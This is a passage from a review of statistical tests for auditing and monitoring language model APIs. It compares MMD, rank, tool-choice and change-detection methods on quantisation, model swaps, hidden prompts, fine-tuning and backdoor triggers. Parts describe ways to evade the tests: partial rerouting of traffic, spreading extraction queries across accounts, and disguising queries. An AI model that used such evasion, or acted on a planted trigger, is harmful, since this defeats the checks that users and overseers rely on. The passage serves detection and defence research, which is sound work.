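The weakest result was for rounding to 16 bits. The Hamming test had little power against this change with ten completions per prompt, and its power grew slowly as the sample increased to 100. Other tests eventually detected the change every time. Gao and colleagues concluded that the two precisions differ in ways that the Hamming kernel captures poorly. If so, rounding would be a natural example of a difference in combinations of tokens.

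However, the way they drew their samples could produce the same pattern. For each prompt, they first generated 15,000 completions from the 32-bit model and 5,000 from each changed version, then drew every sample from these completions with replacement. The same completion can therefore appear twice in a sample, and this happens three times as often for a changed version.

With 100 completions per prompt, the candidate's sample of 2,500 contains about 25 repeated pairs of this kind, and the reference sample about eight. To set the threshold, Gao and colleagues drew both samples from the 32-bit store, where matches between the two samples cancel the repeats within them. When the samples come from different stores, nothing cancels the repeats. Even if the two models were identical and never wrote the same text twice, the exact-match estimate would be almost six standard deviations above zero,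 so the test would reject nearly every time.

The published figures fit this explanation. With ten completions per prompt, repeated draws alone would make the exact-match test reject about 1 per cent of the time for an unchanged model and 4 per cent for a changed one. On the Wikipedia prompts, the measured rates were 1 to 2 per cent for the unchanged model and 3 to 6 per cent for the changed ones.

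The 16-bit experiment is therefore weak evidence of a high-frequency difference. The Hamming results at ten completions per prompt are not in doubt, because one repeated text has little effect on an average over thousands of partly similar pairs. There may also be a real difference between the two precisions, since Llama 3.1 8B averaged 67 per cent accuracy at 32 bits and 39 per cent at 16 bits on 20 coding problems.

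### Swapping one model for another

Replacing a model with another usually changes the outputs much more than compressing it does. Gao and colleagues compared 13 models, eight with public weights and five from OpenAI, and used each of five public-weight models in turn as the reference. They compared characters rather than tokens because the models divide text into tokens differently, and they again used 250 completions from each model.

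The Hamming test detected every swap 100 per cent of the time, except for swaps within the Llama family. Its lowest detection rate was 53 per cent, when Llama 3.1 8B replaced Llama 3.1 70B. The test also detected a change of temperature from 1 to 0.5 or 1.5 at least 97 per cent of the time in the three models tested.

The estimated distances were generally smaller between models from the same family than between models of the same size, which suggests that training data matters more than scale. Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 were close, but one version of GPT-4 was surprisingly far from GPT-3.5 Turbo. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) uses the Hamming MMD as a baseline for identifying which earlier model a given model came from, ranking the possible parents by their distance from it.

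By contrast, *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) compared several models with GPT-4 and found a significant difference for only two, SmolLM and Llama 3.1. Separately trained models practically never have identical output distributions, so the test almost certainly missed differences between GPT-4 and the other models.

Their test is a relative of the MMD test, but it works on meaning instead of wording.

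1. Sample answers from both models and turn each answer into a sentence embedding.
2. Collect the cosine similarities between pairs of reference answers.
3. Collect the similarities between reference answers and candidate answers.
4. Measure how far apart these two sets of similarities are with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard distance between distributions.
5. Shuffle the answers to get a p-value.

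Unlike the MMD, this statistic compares the whole distribution of the similarities, not just their averages. It doesn't use the similarities between pairs of candidate answers. The test probably detected few differences because the sample was small, the prompt was fixed, and the embeddings lose detail. Rauba and colleagues state that a failure to reject means only that the test found no shift in meaning under the chosen similarity measure. They consider the insensitivity to wording an advantage because two answers can recommend the same treatment in different words.

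They also used the test to check whether putting an instruction such as "Act as a doctor" or "Act as a comedian" before a healthcare question changed a model's answers. For GPT-4, none of the four medical roles changed the answers significantly, but two of the four unrelated roles did. For Gemma 2 9B, three medical roles changed the answers significantly and no unrelated role did. Rauba and colleagues take this as a sign that smaller models are less robust. However, they tested 72 combinations of model and role, so chance alone would produce three or four significant results at level 0.05.

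### Nearest neighbours in place of averages

The ASK-NN test of Zakharov and colleagues also starts from embeddings, but it uses nearest neighbours instead of average similarities. It pools the two samples, finds the nearest neighbours of each reference point, and counts how many are also reference points. If the distributions are the same and the samples are of equal size, about half of the neighbours should be reference points. The count is higher when the candidate's points lie elsewhere.

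On artificial data with 250 points in each sample, the MMD test and a classical test of means did best when only the mean changed. ASK-NN did best when only the variance changed, with the MMD test close behind. In the comparison of human and GPT-4 abstracts, ASK-NN's original threshold formula gave unreliable false-alarm rates, and shuffling the labels corrected this.

Zakharov and colleagues also tried to detect hallucinations, statements that a model's source material doesn't support. The two samples were the model's internal states while it processed the prompt and while it wrote the answer. They reasoned that an unsupported answer should be less closely related to the prompt. Their measure was the probability that a hallucinated answer scores higher than a sound one, so guessing gives 0.5. Across three datasets and two models, the MMD scored between 0.53 and 0.73 and ASK-NN between 0.54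 and 0.78. These scores are too low for either method to be a reliable detector on its own.

None of these experiments compares two AI models, and ASK-NN is poorly suited to finding rare behaviour in a candidate. It counts only the neighbours of reference points, so a tight cluster of odd candidate outputs adds nothing to the count. If 1 per cent of the candidate's outputs are odd and far from all the others, the reference points have slightly fewer candidate points near them. The share of their nearest neighbours that belong to the reference sample then rises from 50 to 50.25 per cent. The tester would need several hundred thousand outputs from each model to detect that rise reliably.

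### When only some replies come from another model

A provider might send only a fraction of requests to a cheaper model to save money or balance its load. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, simulated this with two 70-billion-parameter Llama models. For each, they mixed completions from the original model and its 8-bit version, raising the 8-bit share from zero to 100 per cent in steps of 20. The rest of the design followed Gao and colleagues, with 25 Wikipedia prompts, 50-token completions, the Hamming kernel and a significance level of 0.05.

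The test worked well when the 8-bit model generated every completion, but its power fell to about 0.05 when that model generated only 20 per cent of them. By the mixture identity, the squared MMD at that share is one twenty-fifth of its full value. If the full value equals five standard deviations of the estimate, the diluted value equals 0.2, and the test rejects about 7 per cent of the time. Recovering the original signal would take 25 times as many completions per prompt.

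For smaller models, Cai and colleagues found that the test's power was below 0.2 even when every reply came from the compressed version. Gao and colleagues had measured a power of 0.79 for 8-bit rounding in Llama 3 8B when comparing tokens, and 0.30 when comparing characters. Results for subtle changes evidently depend heavily on the details of the set-up.

Other methods that use only text did no better at detecting compression. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers on 10,000 texts from each version of a model to tell which version had written a given text. Across four models and two kinds of 8-bit compression, accuracy was between 48.7 and 51.7 per cent, no better than guessing. A classifier labels each text separately, whereas a two-sample test can combine weak evidence from hundreds of texts. Benchmark scores also barely changed. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, Llama 3 70B scored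 78.2 per cent before compression and 77.8 per cent after.

### A test based on ranks

A tester who has the reference model's weights can also use its token probabilities. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test that uses them.

1. Send each prompt once to the candidate and 100 times to the reference model.
2. Score every reply. For each token, find its position in the reference model's list of possible next tokens, ordered from most to least probable. The score is the average logarithm of these positions, so surprising replies score high.
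3. Find where the candidate's score ranks among the 100 reference scores for the same prompt.
4. Check whether the ranks from all the prompts are spread evenly between lowest and highest, as they should be if the models are the same.

Zhu and colleagues compared this with the Hamming MMD test on prompts from real conversations with ChatGPT. Both tests used 100 candidate replies of up to 30 tokens, at temperature 0.5. In each experiment, they varied the share of replies written by a changed model from zero to 100 per cent. The table gives each test's score, which is its average power over all these shares. A test that never does better than its false-alarm rate scores 0.05.

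| Change | Rank test | MMD test |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden jailbreak prompt (six cases) | 0.86 to 0.90 | 0.75 to 0.82 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 4-bit | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Mistral 7B, 4-bit | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 4-bit | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 8-bit | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Mistral 7B, 8-bit | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 8-bit | 0.05 | 0.04 |

A hidden jailbreak prompt is an instruction, invisible to the user, that tells the model to ignore its safety rules. Both tests detected these prompts far more easily than they detected compression. The MMD test scored 0.75 to 0.82. If its power jumped from 0.05 to 1 at a single share, that share would be between 19 and 26 per cent. The same calculation gives 11 to 15 per cent for the rank test.

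The comparison favours the rank test in some ways. The rank test covered 100 prompts, while the MMD test used ten prompts with ten replies each. The rank test also used 10,000 reference replies and the reference model's token probabilities, which the MMD test did not have. But this extra information doesn't fully explain the rank test's better results. A simpler test that used the same scores without ranking them prompt by prompt did almost as well on the hidden prompts but much worse on compression.

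These results suggest roughly how much data the tests would need to detect a much rarer change. The MMD test starts to detect a hidden prompt reliably when the prompt affects about a quarter of 100 replies. By the mixture identity, detecting a share of 1 per cent would require 625 times as many replies to the same ten prompts, or about 62,500. If every changed reply is more surprising than all 100 reference replies, the rank test has about an even chance of rejecting with 100 prompts when 10 per cent of the replies are changed. It needs about 10,000 prompts to have the same chance when 1 per cent are changed. At that share, the perfect checker described earlier needs only about 300 replies.

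Like other scores based on the reference model's probabilities, the rank test can miss a fluent reply that reverses the meaning of an instruction.

### False alarms from harmless differences

Zhu and colleagues also ran the same weights on two types of graphics processor. At level 0.05, the MMD test rejected in 8 to 14 per cent of trials, and the rank test in 6 to 9 per cent. Different hardware rounds numbers slightly differently, so the two output distributions may not have been exactly equal, but most testers would still consider these rejections false alarms.

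A formatting fault had a much larger effect. One provider's service left out the space at the start of each reply from Mistral 7B, and the MMD test rejected every time. When Zhu and colleagues restored the space, the rejection rate fell to 21 per cent. The same weakness makes the Hamming kernel exaggerate the effect of an extra word at the start. The rank test rejected only 19 per cent of the time even with the space missing.

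### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning a model on one subject can detectably change its outputs on another. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B with a small learning rate on 1,000 examples, either from the Wikipedia task or from a set of coding instructions. They tested each saved version on Wikipedia passages. The Hamming test had a power above 50 per cent after one pass through the data (42 training steps). Its power rose sooner for the model trained on Wikipedia, but the model trained on code was also detectable from the start.

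Gao and colleagues conclude that the effects of full fine-tuning are hard to confine to one kind of input. In this experiment, the test detected a broad difference even though the training data was narrow.

Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B separately on Alpaca, a set of harmless instructions, and on BeaverTails, a set of questions and answers that includes harmful ones. Each model trained on 500 examples for five passes through the data. The test prompts were again ordinary conversations. The rank test detected changes within the first pass, about 16 training steps. All the tests gained power with further training, and the rank test remained more powerful than the MMD test throughout.

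Harmless and harmful training both made the models detectable, so a tester can't tell from a rejection alone whether the training was harmful.

Neither experiment tested a change with narrow effects, such as a model that gives bad advice on one subject but otherwise writes as before. The model that Dubiński and colleagues trained on fish recipes is closer to this. With the signal and noise assumed earlier for a distinctive behaviour, an MMD test would need about 710 answers to the fishing-trip message from each model to detect the misalignment itself, compared with 33 for a perfect checker.

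### No experiment with a planted trigger

A limited search of the literature found no experiment that runs an MMD test on a language model with a planted trigger or a rare harmful behaviour at a known rate, though one may exist. The closest substitutes are the mixtures that Cai and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues tested, but those results don't apply directly. Each affected reply came from a model that had changed as a whole, and the lowest nonzero share that Cai and colleagues tried was 20 per cent. In a backdoored model, the behaviour depends on the prompt, and ordinary replies may change too.

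In the "Quartz ledger" example from *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, the poisoned model follows the user's wrong suggestion almost every time the phrase is present. If the prompt includes the phrase and a question that the reference model always answers correctly, four answers from each model would in theory be enough to detect the difference. Only two of the 70 possible splits separate the answers completely, so the p-value would be 2/70, or about 0.03.

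Without the phrase, the test has to rely on side effects of the training, and theory doesn't predict how large those are. The fine-tuning results suggest they could be large enough to detect, but nobody in those experiments tried to keep ordinary behaviour unchanged, as an attacker would.

An experiment could settle this by comparing a poisoned model with one fine-tuned on the same questions without the poison. If the reference were an unmodified model, the test would probably detect the fine-tuning itself. The experiment would first leave the trigger out of every prompt to measure the poison's side effects, then add it to one prompt in 10, one in 100 and one in 1,000 to see how quickly the test's power falls.

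## How do output comparisons work as audits and monitors of deployed models?

An auditor of a commercial service sees only its replies and has to work out what a rejection means, whereas a researcher running an experiment already knows how the candidate model differs from the reference.

### Auditing endpoints against a reference

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied their Hamming MMD test to 31 endpoints that nine companies used to serve four Llama models. Meta publishes these models' weights, so an auditor can run the reference model independently.

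Providers commonly run the models at 32-bit or 16-bit precision, and the audit allowed either. Its composite null hypothesis was therefore that the endpoint's distribution equals at least one of the two reference distributions. An endpoint failed only if the test rejected both. If an endpoint serves the 16-bit model, the chance of rejecting both references can't exceed the chance of rejecting the 16-bit one, so the false-alarm rate stays at or below the test's significance level. Requiring both rejections somewhat reduces the test's power.

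The tests used a significance level of 0.01 and an average of ten completions per prompt. They compared characters because APIs often return text rather than tokens. Every endpoint received 25 Wikipedia prompts, and endpoints for the two smallest models also received 20 coding problems and 20 general instructions. Gao and colleagues repeated each test on ten samples and failed an endpoint if at least half of the ten results were rejections. One test cost between $0.14 and $0.93 on the most expensive endpoint, and all three tests together cost less than two cents on the cheapest.

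Eleven of the 31 endpoints failed: all four of Perplexity's, three of Amazon's, two of Groq's, and one each from Fireworks and Replicate. The Wikipedia prompts alone would have caught only eight. The squared MMD between Perplexity's Llama 3 8B and the published weights was 0.03, about the same as between Llama 3 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Perplexity's replies also varied less than the reference's, as they would at a lower temperature.

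Requiring at least half the samples to fail makes it very unlikely that an endpoint serving the unmodified model is flagged, but it also lets subtle changes through. In the controlled experiments, the test detected 8-bit rounding of Llama 3 8B 30 per cent of the time when it compared characters at a significance level of 0.05. At that rate, an endpoint would fail on at least five of ten independent samples only 15 per cent of the time. Together AI disclosed that it used quantisation, yet its endpoints passed every test. The paper declares that Percy Liang, one of the three researchers, co-founded Together AI. Because the test can miss such changes, a failure is much stronger evidence than a pass.

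In a more recent audit, *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined "shadow APIs", which resell access to closed models such as GPT-5 without documenting where the replies come from. They found 17 such services in use in 187 research papers and audited eight models on each of three services, using the official APIs as the reference. LLMmap, which identifies a model from its answers to a fixed set of questions, found a model other than the advertised one at 11 of the 24 endpoints. On two services, "GPT-5" most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model. The Hamming MMD test rejected 11 endpoints on competition mathematics and 16 on science questions.

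The choice of prompts affected these results too. All three services' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the MMD test on mathematics, and LLMmap identified them correctly. But on a set of medical exam questions, the three versions averaged 37 per cent accuracy, compared with 84 per cent for the official API. Zhang and colleagues could not establish the cause. They also tested both methods on six endpoints they had set up with known models. The MMD test missed 19 per cent of substitutions and raised false alarms 5 per cent of the time. LLMmap missed 5 per cent of substitutions and raised false alarms 3 per cent of the time.

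Newer tests aim to use fewer requests. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, 2026) reports high detection rates across 240 substitutions among 16 models, using five fixed questions and 250 requests per audit. *API-TAIL* (2026) needs only one reply per prompt. It scores that reply by its likelihood under the claimed model instead of generating reference replies.

Detecting a difference doesn't show how much it matters to users. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) found that its drift measures had little association with accuracy on science questions, though extreme drift coincided with falling pass rates on long command-line tasks.

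### Hidden prompts and tool choices

A provider can change a model's replies without changing its weights, and many do so by adding a system prompt, an instruction the customer does not see. *AgentProv* tested five small models with three system prompts: a single space, "You are a helpful assistant", and a customer-service instruction of about 50 tokens. The weights were the same in all 15 cases, but the Hamming test rejected in 10 of them and the rank test of Zhu and colleagues in 8.

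*AgentProv* counts these rejections as false alarms because it tests whether the provider serves the claimed weights. A customer who wants to know whether the service behaves as before may consider them correct. An auditor has to decide which of these questions to answer before choosing a test.

*AgentProv* checks the weights by looking at which tools an agent chooses. Each of 20 templates gives the model a task and several tools that would do it equally well, such as three calendar programs with different names. The auditor collects 50 choices per template, with the tools in random order, and applies a delta kernel, which compares choices within the same template by exact match.

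Exact matching works well here because each template has only four to six options, so choices repeat often. But a model could start giving dangerous advice in its text without changing its tool choices.

The test distinguished all 630 pairs of 36 different models and raised no false alarms when it compared each model with itself. The Hamming test did equally well. The tool test rejected in only 1 of the 15 cases with the added system prompts. It rejected two of nine commercial endpoints, while the Hamming test rejected eight and the rank test seven. Five of the nine endpoints reported more prompt tokens than the auditor had sent, which suggests a hidden system prompt. The endpoints' true configurations are unknown, so nobody can say which verdicts were right. An audit takes 1,000 requests and costs less than a dollar.

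A provider can evade this test by sending only some requests to a cheaper model. The table shows the results when GPT-4o-mini replaced GPT-4o for part of the traffic. The statistic estimates the squared MMD and includes comparisons of each output with itself, so it is above zero even with no substitution. Following the mixture identity, the prediction multiplies the full difference by the square of the replaced share, then adds the no-substitution baseline.

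| Share of requests replaced | Measured statistic (×10⁻⁵) | Predicted (×10⁻⁵) | Detected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6.7 | – | Yes |
| 80% | 4.5 | 4.6 | Yes |
| 60% | 2.9 | 2.9 | Yes |
| 50% | 2.5 | 2.2 | No |
| 30% | 1.2 | 1.3 | No |
| 0% | 0.75 | – | No |

The provider could therefore send half of the requests to a substitute model without detection. Rerouting only some requests does less to weaken a test that looks for telltale answers. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) uses questions to which the substitute gives a revealing answer with probability q. If the provider reroutes a fraction ε of requests, the number of requests needed for detection is the earlier count for a perfect checker, with εq in place of ε. With ε = 0.1 and q = 0.5, 60 requests give a 95 per cent chance of detection.

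### Watching one endpoint over time

A company's direct customers usually have no independent reference for a closed model. *From Models to Services* (2026) notes that they can only compare the API with its own past samples. Frequent checks need to be cheap, and B3IT, the method Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues present in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026), reduces the cost by choosing unusually sensitive prompts.

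A language model gives every possible next token a score and picks each token with probability proportional to e^(score/T), where T is the temperature. If two tokens tie for the highest score and no other token comes close, each appears about half the time. If an update then raises one of the two scores by 0.03, the split at T = 1 becomes about 51 to 49, which takes tens of thousands of replies to detect. At T = 0.01, the same update makes one token 20 times as likely as the other, and a handful of replies is enough to detect it. A prompt where one token scores well above the rest would give the same answer before and after the update. Chauvin and colleagues prove that, as the temperature approaches zero, the signal-to-noise ratio for almost any small change in the weights grows without limit on prompts with tied top tokens and falls to zero on other prompts.

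Exact ties between scores should almost never occur, but computer rounding can create them, and small variations between runs can change which of two nearly tied scores is higher. The method has three steps.

1. Send many short random prompts at temperature 0, three times each, and keep five that produce more than one first token.
2. Collect 50 first tokens for each of these prompts as the reference.
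3. At every later check, collect three more for each prompt and compare.

The theoretical version of the test rejects if any token appears in one sample but not in the other. This rule would be unusable with only three new answers per prompt. When two tokens are equally likely, three answers miss one of them a quarter of the time, so with five such prompts an unchanged model would fail 76 per cent of checks. The experiments instead use a threshold on the total variation distance between the old and new answers, averaged over the prompts.

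Chauvin and colleagues tested B3IT on nine open models that they had altered by fine-tuning, deleting weights or adding noise. They measured the probability that a test gives a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one, which is 0.5 for guessing. B3IT reached 0.90 with hourly checks that cost $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1 prices. The Hamming MMD test reached 0.61 at a similar cost and needed $67 a year to reach 0.88. When the only change was a single training step on one example, B3IT still reached 0.87.

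They then monitored 53 commercial endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of them, the replacement of a Mistral model with a different one. Monitoring one endpoint hourly would cost about $0.52 a year at these endpoints' prices. The method doesn't work everywhere, because it needs tied prompts, and a search of 131 endpoints found them on only 78 per cent.

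B3IT might also detect side effects of a backdoor added after the reference answers were collected, but it could not distinguish them from the effects of a harmless update.

### Checking repeatedly without extra false alarms

A tester who runs an independent test at level 0.05 every day for 23 days has a 69 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) avoids this with a sequential test, which stays valid however often the tester checks the result.

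The test works like a series of bets. For each prompt, a scoring program rates both models' replies from 0 to 1, for example for toxicity. Call the reference model's score b and the candidate's b′. A small neural network φ, trained only on earlier prompts, turns each score into a number between −1/2 and 1/2. The tester starts with a wealth of 1 and after each prompt multiplies it by

(1 + φ(b) − φ(b′))/e^τ

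where τ is a tolerance for small changes. With τ = 0 and two identical models, φ(b) and φ(b′) have the same average, so no choice of φ can increase the wealth on average. By a result called Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20. The tester rejects when it does.

When τ is positive, the test tolerates any change whose distance is at most τ. Richter and colleagues define this distance as the largest difference in means over the functions that the network can express. This distance has the same form as the MMD, with a neural network in place of the kernel's features.

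In one experiment, researchers removed the safety training from three models by fine-tuning and saved ten versions of each. For Llama 3 8B, the test detected even the versions closest to the original almost 80 per cent of the time within 2,000 prompts. False alarms stayed below 5 per cent over 4,000 prompts. In another experiment, the test needed only about 100 prompts to distinguish Llama 3's translations from those of a better translation model.

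Richter and colleagues say that their test is not designed for highly isolated changes such as backdoors. Even if the scoring program recognises a rare behaviour perfectly and the reference never shows it, the test's formula lets each occurrence at most double the tester's wealth, so reaching 20 takes at least five occurrences. If the behaviour appears in one in 1,000 replies, five occurrences take 5,000 prompts on average, and the test needs more while the network learns what to bet on. The test's tolerance, τ, can also hide a rare behaviour. In a strict toxicity audit, Richter and colleagues set τ to 0.0038, the distance produced by a change of sampling settings. A behaviour in fewer than 0.38 per cent of replies would always fall within that tolerance.

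### Looking for attacks in incoming traffic

A provider can also apply a two-sample test to the prompts it receives. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, look for customers who send a model many queries to train a copy of it. Each query may look ordinary, but together they can shift the distribution of traffic.

The detector turns 1,500 incoming queries into sentence embeddings and computes the squared MMD between them and past normal traffic, using an average of Gaussian kernels with four bandwidths. Its threshold comes from comparisons between batches of normal queries, so it needs no examples of attacks. The table gives average alarm rates for 14 combinations of attack and normal traffic. The Mahalanobis detector measures how far queries lie from the centre of normal traffic, allowing for its spread.

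| Attackers' share of queries | MMD | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (false alarms) | 0.3% | 14.2% |
| 5% | 59.0% | 70.5% |
| 10% | 93.7% | 83.2% |
| 25% | 100% | 91.9% |
| 50% | 100% | 99.0% |

The MMD detector's false-alarm rate is far below the nominal 5 per cent, probably because the threshold is based on single comparisons, while the score for incoming traffic is the average of 20. Averaging reduces the noise, so normal traffic seldom reaches the threshold. A threshold based on averaged scores would be lower and should detect more attacks at the 5 per cent share.

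The number of queries affects detection as much as the attackers' share does. On five of the combinations, with attackers sending 5 per cent of queries, detection rose from 1.2 per cent with 100 queries to 74.4 per cent with 1,500. The mixture identity implies that an attacker who sends 1 per cent of 37,500 queries would be as hard to detect as one who sends 5 per cent of 1,500. An attacker can therefore make detection harder by spreading queries over time or over many accounts.

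The attacker can also choose queries that look more normal. In one experiment, this lowered detection at the 5 per cent share from 84 to 70 per cent, but it also lowered the copied model's accuracy from 76 to 67 per cent.

The detector depends on a clean record of normal traffic. When attack queries made up 5 per cent of that record, it raised false alarms on 63 per cent of clean batches and caught only 0.3 per cent of batches with the same share of attack queries. This happened because the record now matched the contaminated batches instead of the clean ones.

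*Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety* (ICML 2026 workshop) applies a similar idea to jailbreaks sent by users. It compares the model's internal states on batches of prompts, using a test that adapts to the data. On a set of jailbreaks for Llama 3, it detected attacks significantly better than standard two-sample tests. It also identifies which features differ, which showed that these jailbreaks form two largely separate groups: direct requests and requests wrapped in some kind of scaffolding.

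### Three bugs in August 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three bugs that made some of Claude's replies worse in August and early September 2025. From 5 August, the first bug sent about 0.8 per cent of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. A change on 29 August increased the share, which reached 16 per cent in the worst hour, on 31 August. On Amazon's platform the share peaked at 0.18 per cent.

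Anthropic's checks relied mainly on benchmarks and did not catch the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A benchmark that scores only the final answer misses a mistake that the model later corrects, but a two-sample test on the full text can count it as a difference.

The early stage would still have been hard to detect with a kernel test. Under the signal and noise assumed earlier for a distinctive behaviour, the test needs about 210 replies from each version when 16 per cent of replies are affected, 84,000 at 0.8 per cent and 1.7 million at 0.18 per cent. Degraded replies were probably fairly similar to normal ones, so the real numbers would be higher. An hourly test might have detected the degradation in the worst hour, but probably not in the preceding three weeks.

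Once a request went to a wrong server, later messages in the same conversation usually went there too. A tester could therefore have done better by starting many conversations, sending several messages in each, and testing each conversation separately. If 0.8 per cent of requests go to a wrong server, about 375 conversations give a 95 per cent chance that at least one starts there. Most replies in that conversation would be affected, so normal replies would no longer dilute the difference. The tester would still need enough messages per conversation to pass a threshold strict enough for 375 tests.

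The second bug occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into replies to English prompts, or obvious syntax errors into code. One wrong character in a long reply would barely change the value of a Hamming kernel. A program that checks for unexpected characters can detect the bug from a single example, and Anthropic has since added such a check to its deployment process.

The third bug sometimes removed the most probable token from consideration. Whether this happened depended on apparently unrelated conditions, such as how many requests the server processed together, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. A prompt with one clear top token, run at temperature 0, would be a good test for the bug, because any other answer would be suspicious. The tester would have to send it to the live service many times under ordinary load. Anthropic now plans to run its quality evaluations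 continuously on production systems.

A sensitive test on those systems would also need a separate reference for each type of hardware. Anthropic serves Claude on three kinds of chip, and Zhu and colleagues found that running the same weights on even two graphics processors can raise the rejection rate above its nominal level.

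## Which other methods look for rare behaviour, and what do they find?

Even a tester with a perfect checker needs about three million random outputs to find a behaviour that appears in one output in a million. Several methods need far fewer because they use more than the text of random outputs. They use the probabilities a model assigns to its outputs, compare two models in ways that bring out their differences, or examine a model's weights or activations.

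### Forecasting from the largest probabilities

If a model produces a particular sentence with probability 10⁻⁹, the sentence will almost certainly not appear in a few thousand samples. But a tester who can see the model's token probabilities can calculate that figure from a single pass through the network by multiplying the probabilities of the sentence's tokens. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use such probabilities in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* to predict what a model will do on far more queries than anyone has tested. They define the elicitation probability p of a query as the chance that the model's answer shows a chosen behaviour.

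1. Draw a few hundred queries from the distribution expected in use.
2. Compute p for each query, either from token probabilities or by sampling many answers.
3. Convert each p to a score, −log(−log p), and keep the ten highest.
4. Fit a straight line between these scores and the logarithm of the fraction of queries that score at least as high. Extend the line to the fraction 1/n to forecast the worst of n queries.

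The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which describes how the largest values in a sample behave. It implies that −log p for the worst query shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has p = 10⁻⁶ and the worst of 1,000 has p = 10⁻⁴. Then −log₁₀ p shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4. The forecast for 10,000 queries is therefore 10^(−2.67), or about 1 in 460, and for 100,000 about 1 in 60.

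In their main experiment, Jones and colleagues forecast how likely Claude models were to give a fixed sentence of instructions for making a dangerous chemical or biological substance. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000 queries, 86 per cent of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72 per cent were that close, and about a third were too low. A smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku counted any answer that contained a telltale keyword, which required sampling at least 100 answers per query. The method correctly predicted whether the highest probability for any query would exceed one half three times in four.

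The method assumes that future queries come from the same distribution as the tested ones and that the ten highest scores already belong to that distribution's extreme tail. A trigger breaks the second assumption. If one query in 10,000 contains a trigger and none of the 900 tested queries does, the ten highest scores all come from ordinary queries, so the line fitted to them contains no information about the trigger.

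### Sampling where the behaviour is common

Importance sampling estimates a small probability by drawing from a different distribution, the proposal, under which the behaviour is common. Let p(x) be the probability of x under the original distribution and g(x) its probability under the proposal. With k draws x₁, …, x_k from the proposal, the estimate is

(1/k) Σ B(xᵢ) p(xᵢ)/g(xᵢ)

where B(x) is 1 if x shows the behaviour and 0 otherwise. The ratio p/g corrects for the proposal's preference, so the estimate is right on average.

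Suppose a model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 replies, and the proposal gives the same harmful answers 5,000 times as often, or half the time. Each harmful answer from the proposal then counts as 1/5,000. If 250 of 500 draws from the proposal are harmful, the estimated rate for the original model is 250/(500 × 5,000), or 1 in 10,000. With 500 draws from the original model, there would be only a 5 per cent chance of seeing even one harmful answer.

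Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, apply this to complete answers. Their proposal distribution is the model itself with a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers, added to its internal activations to make unsafe answers more likely. They compute the vector from examples of safe and unsafe text, and use a pilot sample to choose how strongly to apply it. A judge model decides which answers are harmful. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling to produce matching estimates, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of about 10⁻⁴.

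Angell and colleagues also show that testing only one answer per prompt can miss harmful behaviour. They gave five models 313 undisguised harmful requests. When Llama 3.1 8B always chose its most probable next token, it complied with 1.6 per cent of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it complied at least once with 74 per cent. More sampling also changed how the models ranked. Llama looked safer than Qwen2.5 7B at first, but not after 1,000 samples per request.

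Importance sampling fails when the proposal misses some of the ways the behaviour can occur, a problem that *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls under-coverage. In the example above, suppose half of the model's harmful answers take a form that the proposal produces only once in 100,000 draws. In 199 runs out of 200, a sample of 500 contains no answer of that form, and the estimate is about half the true value. In the remaining run, one such answer adds 0.01 to the estimate, which is 100 times the true probability. The average over many runs is correct, but the tester has only one run and usually can't tell that anything is missing.

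### Searching for the prompt

The behaviour may instead be rare because few prompts produce it. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, study a simplified version of this problem. They estimate how often a model outputs a given token when each token of the prompt is drawn independently and the model always outputs its most probable next token. They chose output tokens with true probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, measured with 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random prompts, and allowed each method roughly 2¹⁶ (65,536) runs of the model.

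Wu and Hilton's best method on larger models takes a random walk through the space of prompts. Each step changes one token, favouring changes that raise the model's score for the target output. The method then uses the prompts it visited as the sample for importance sampling. Wu and Hilton measure error with a loss that penalises underestimates more than overestimates. On a four-layer model, the walk had an average loss of 1.48, compared with 2.62 for the best constant guess. A loss of 1.48 corresponds to an estimate about 4 times too low or 11 times too high, and a loss of 2.62 to one about 5 times too low or 36 times too high.

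These figures make the method look better than it is, because Wu and Hilton first adjusted the estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that an auditor would not have the true probabilities. Without the adjustment, importance sampling often returns zero for the rarest tokens, because the search finds no prompt that produces them.

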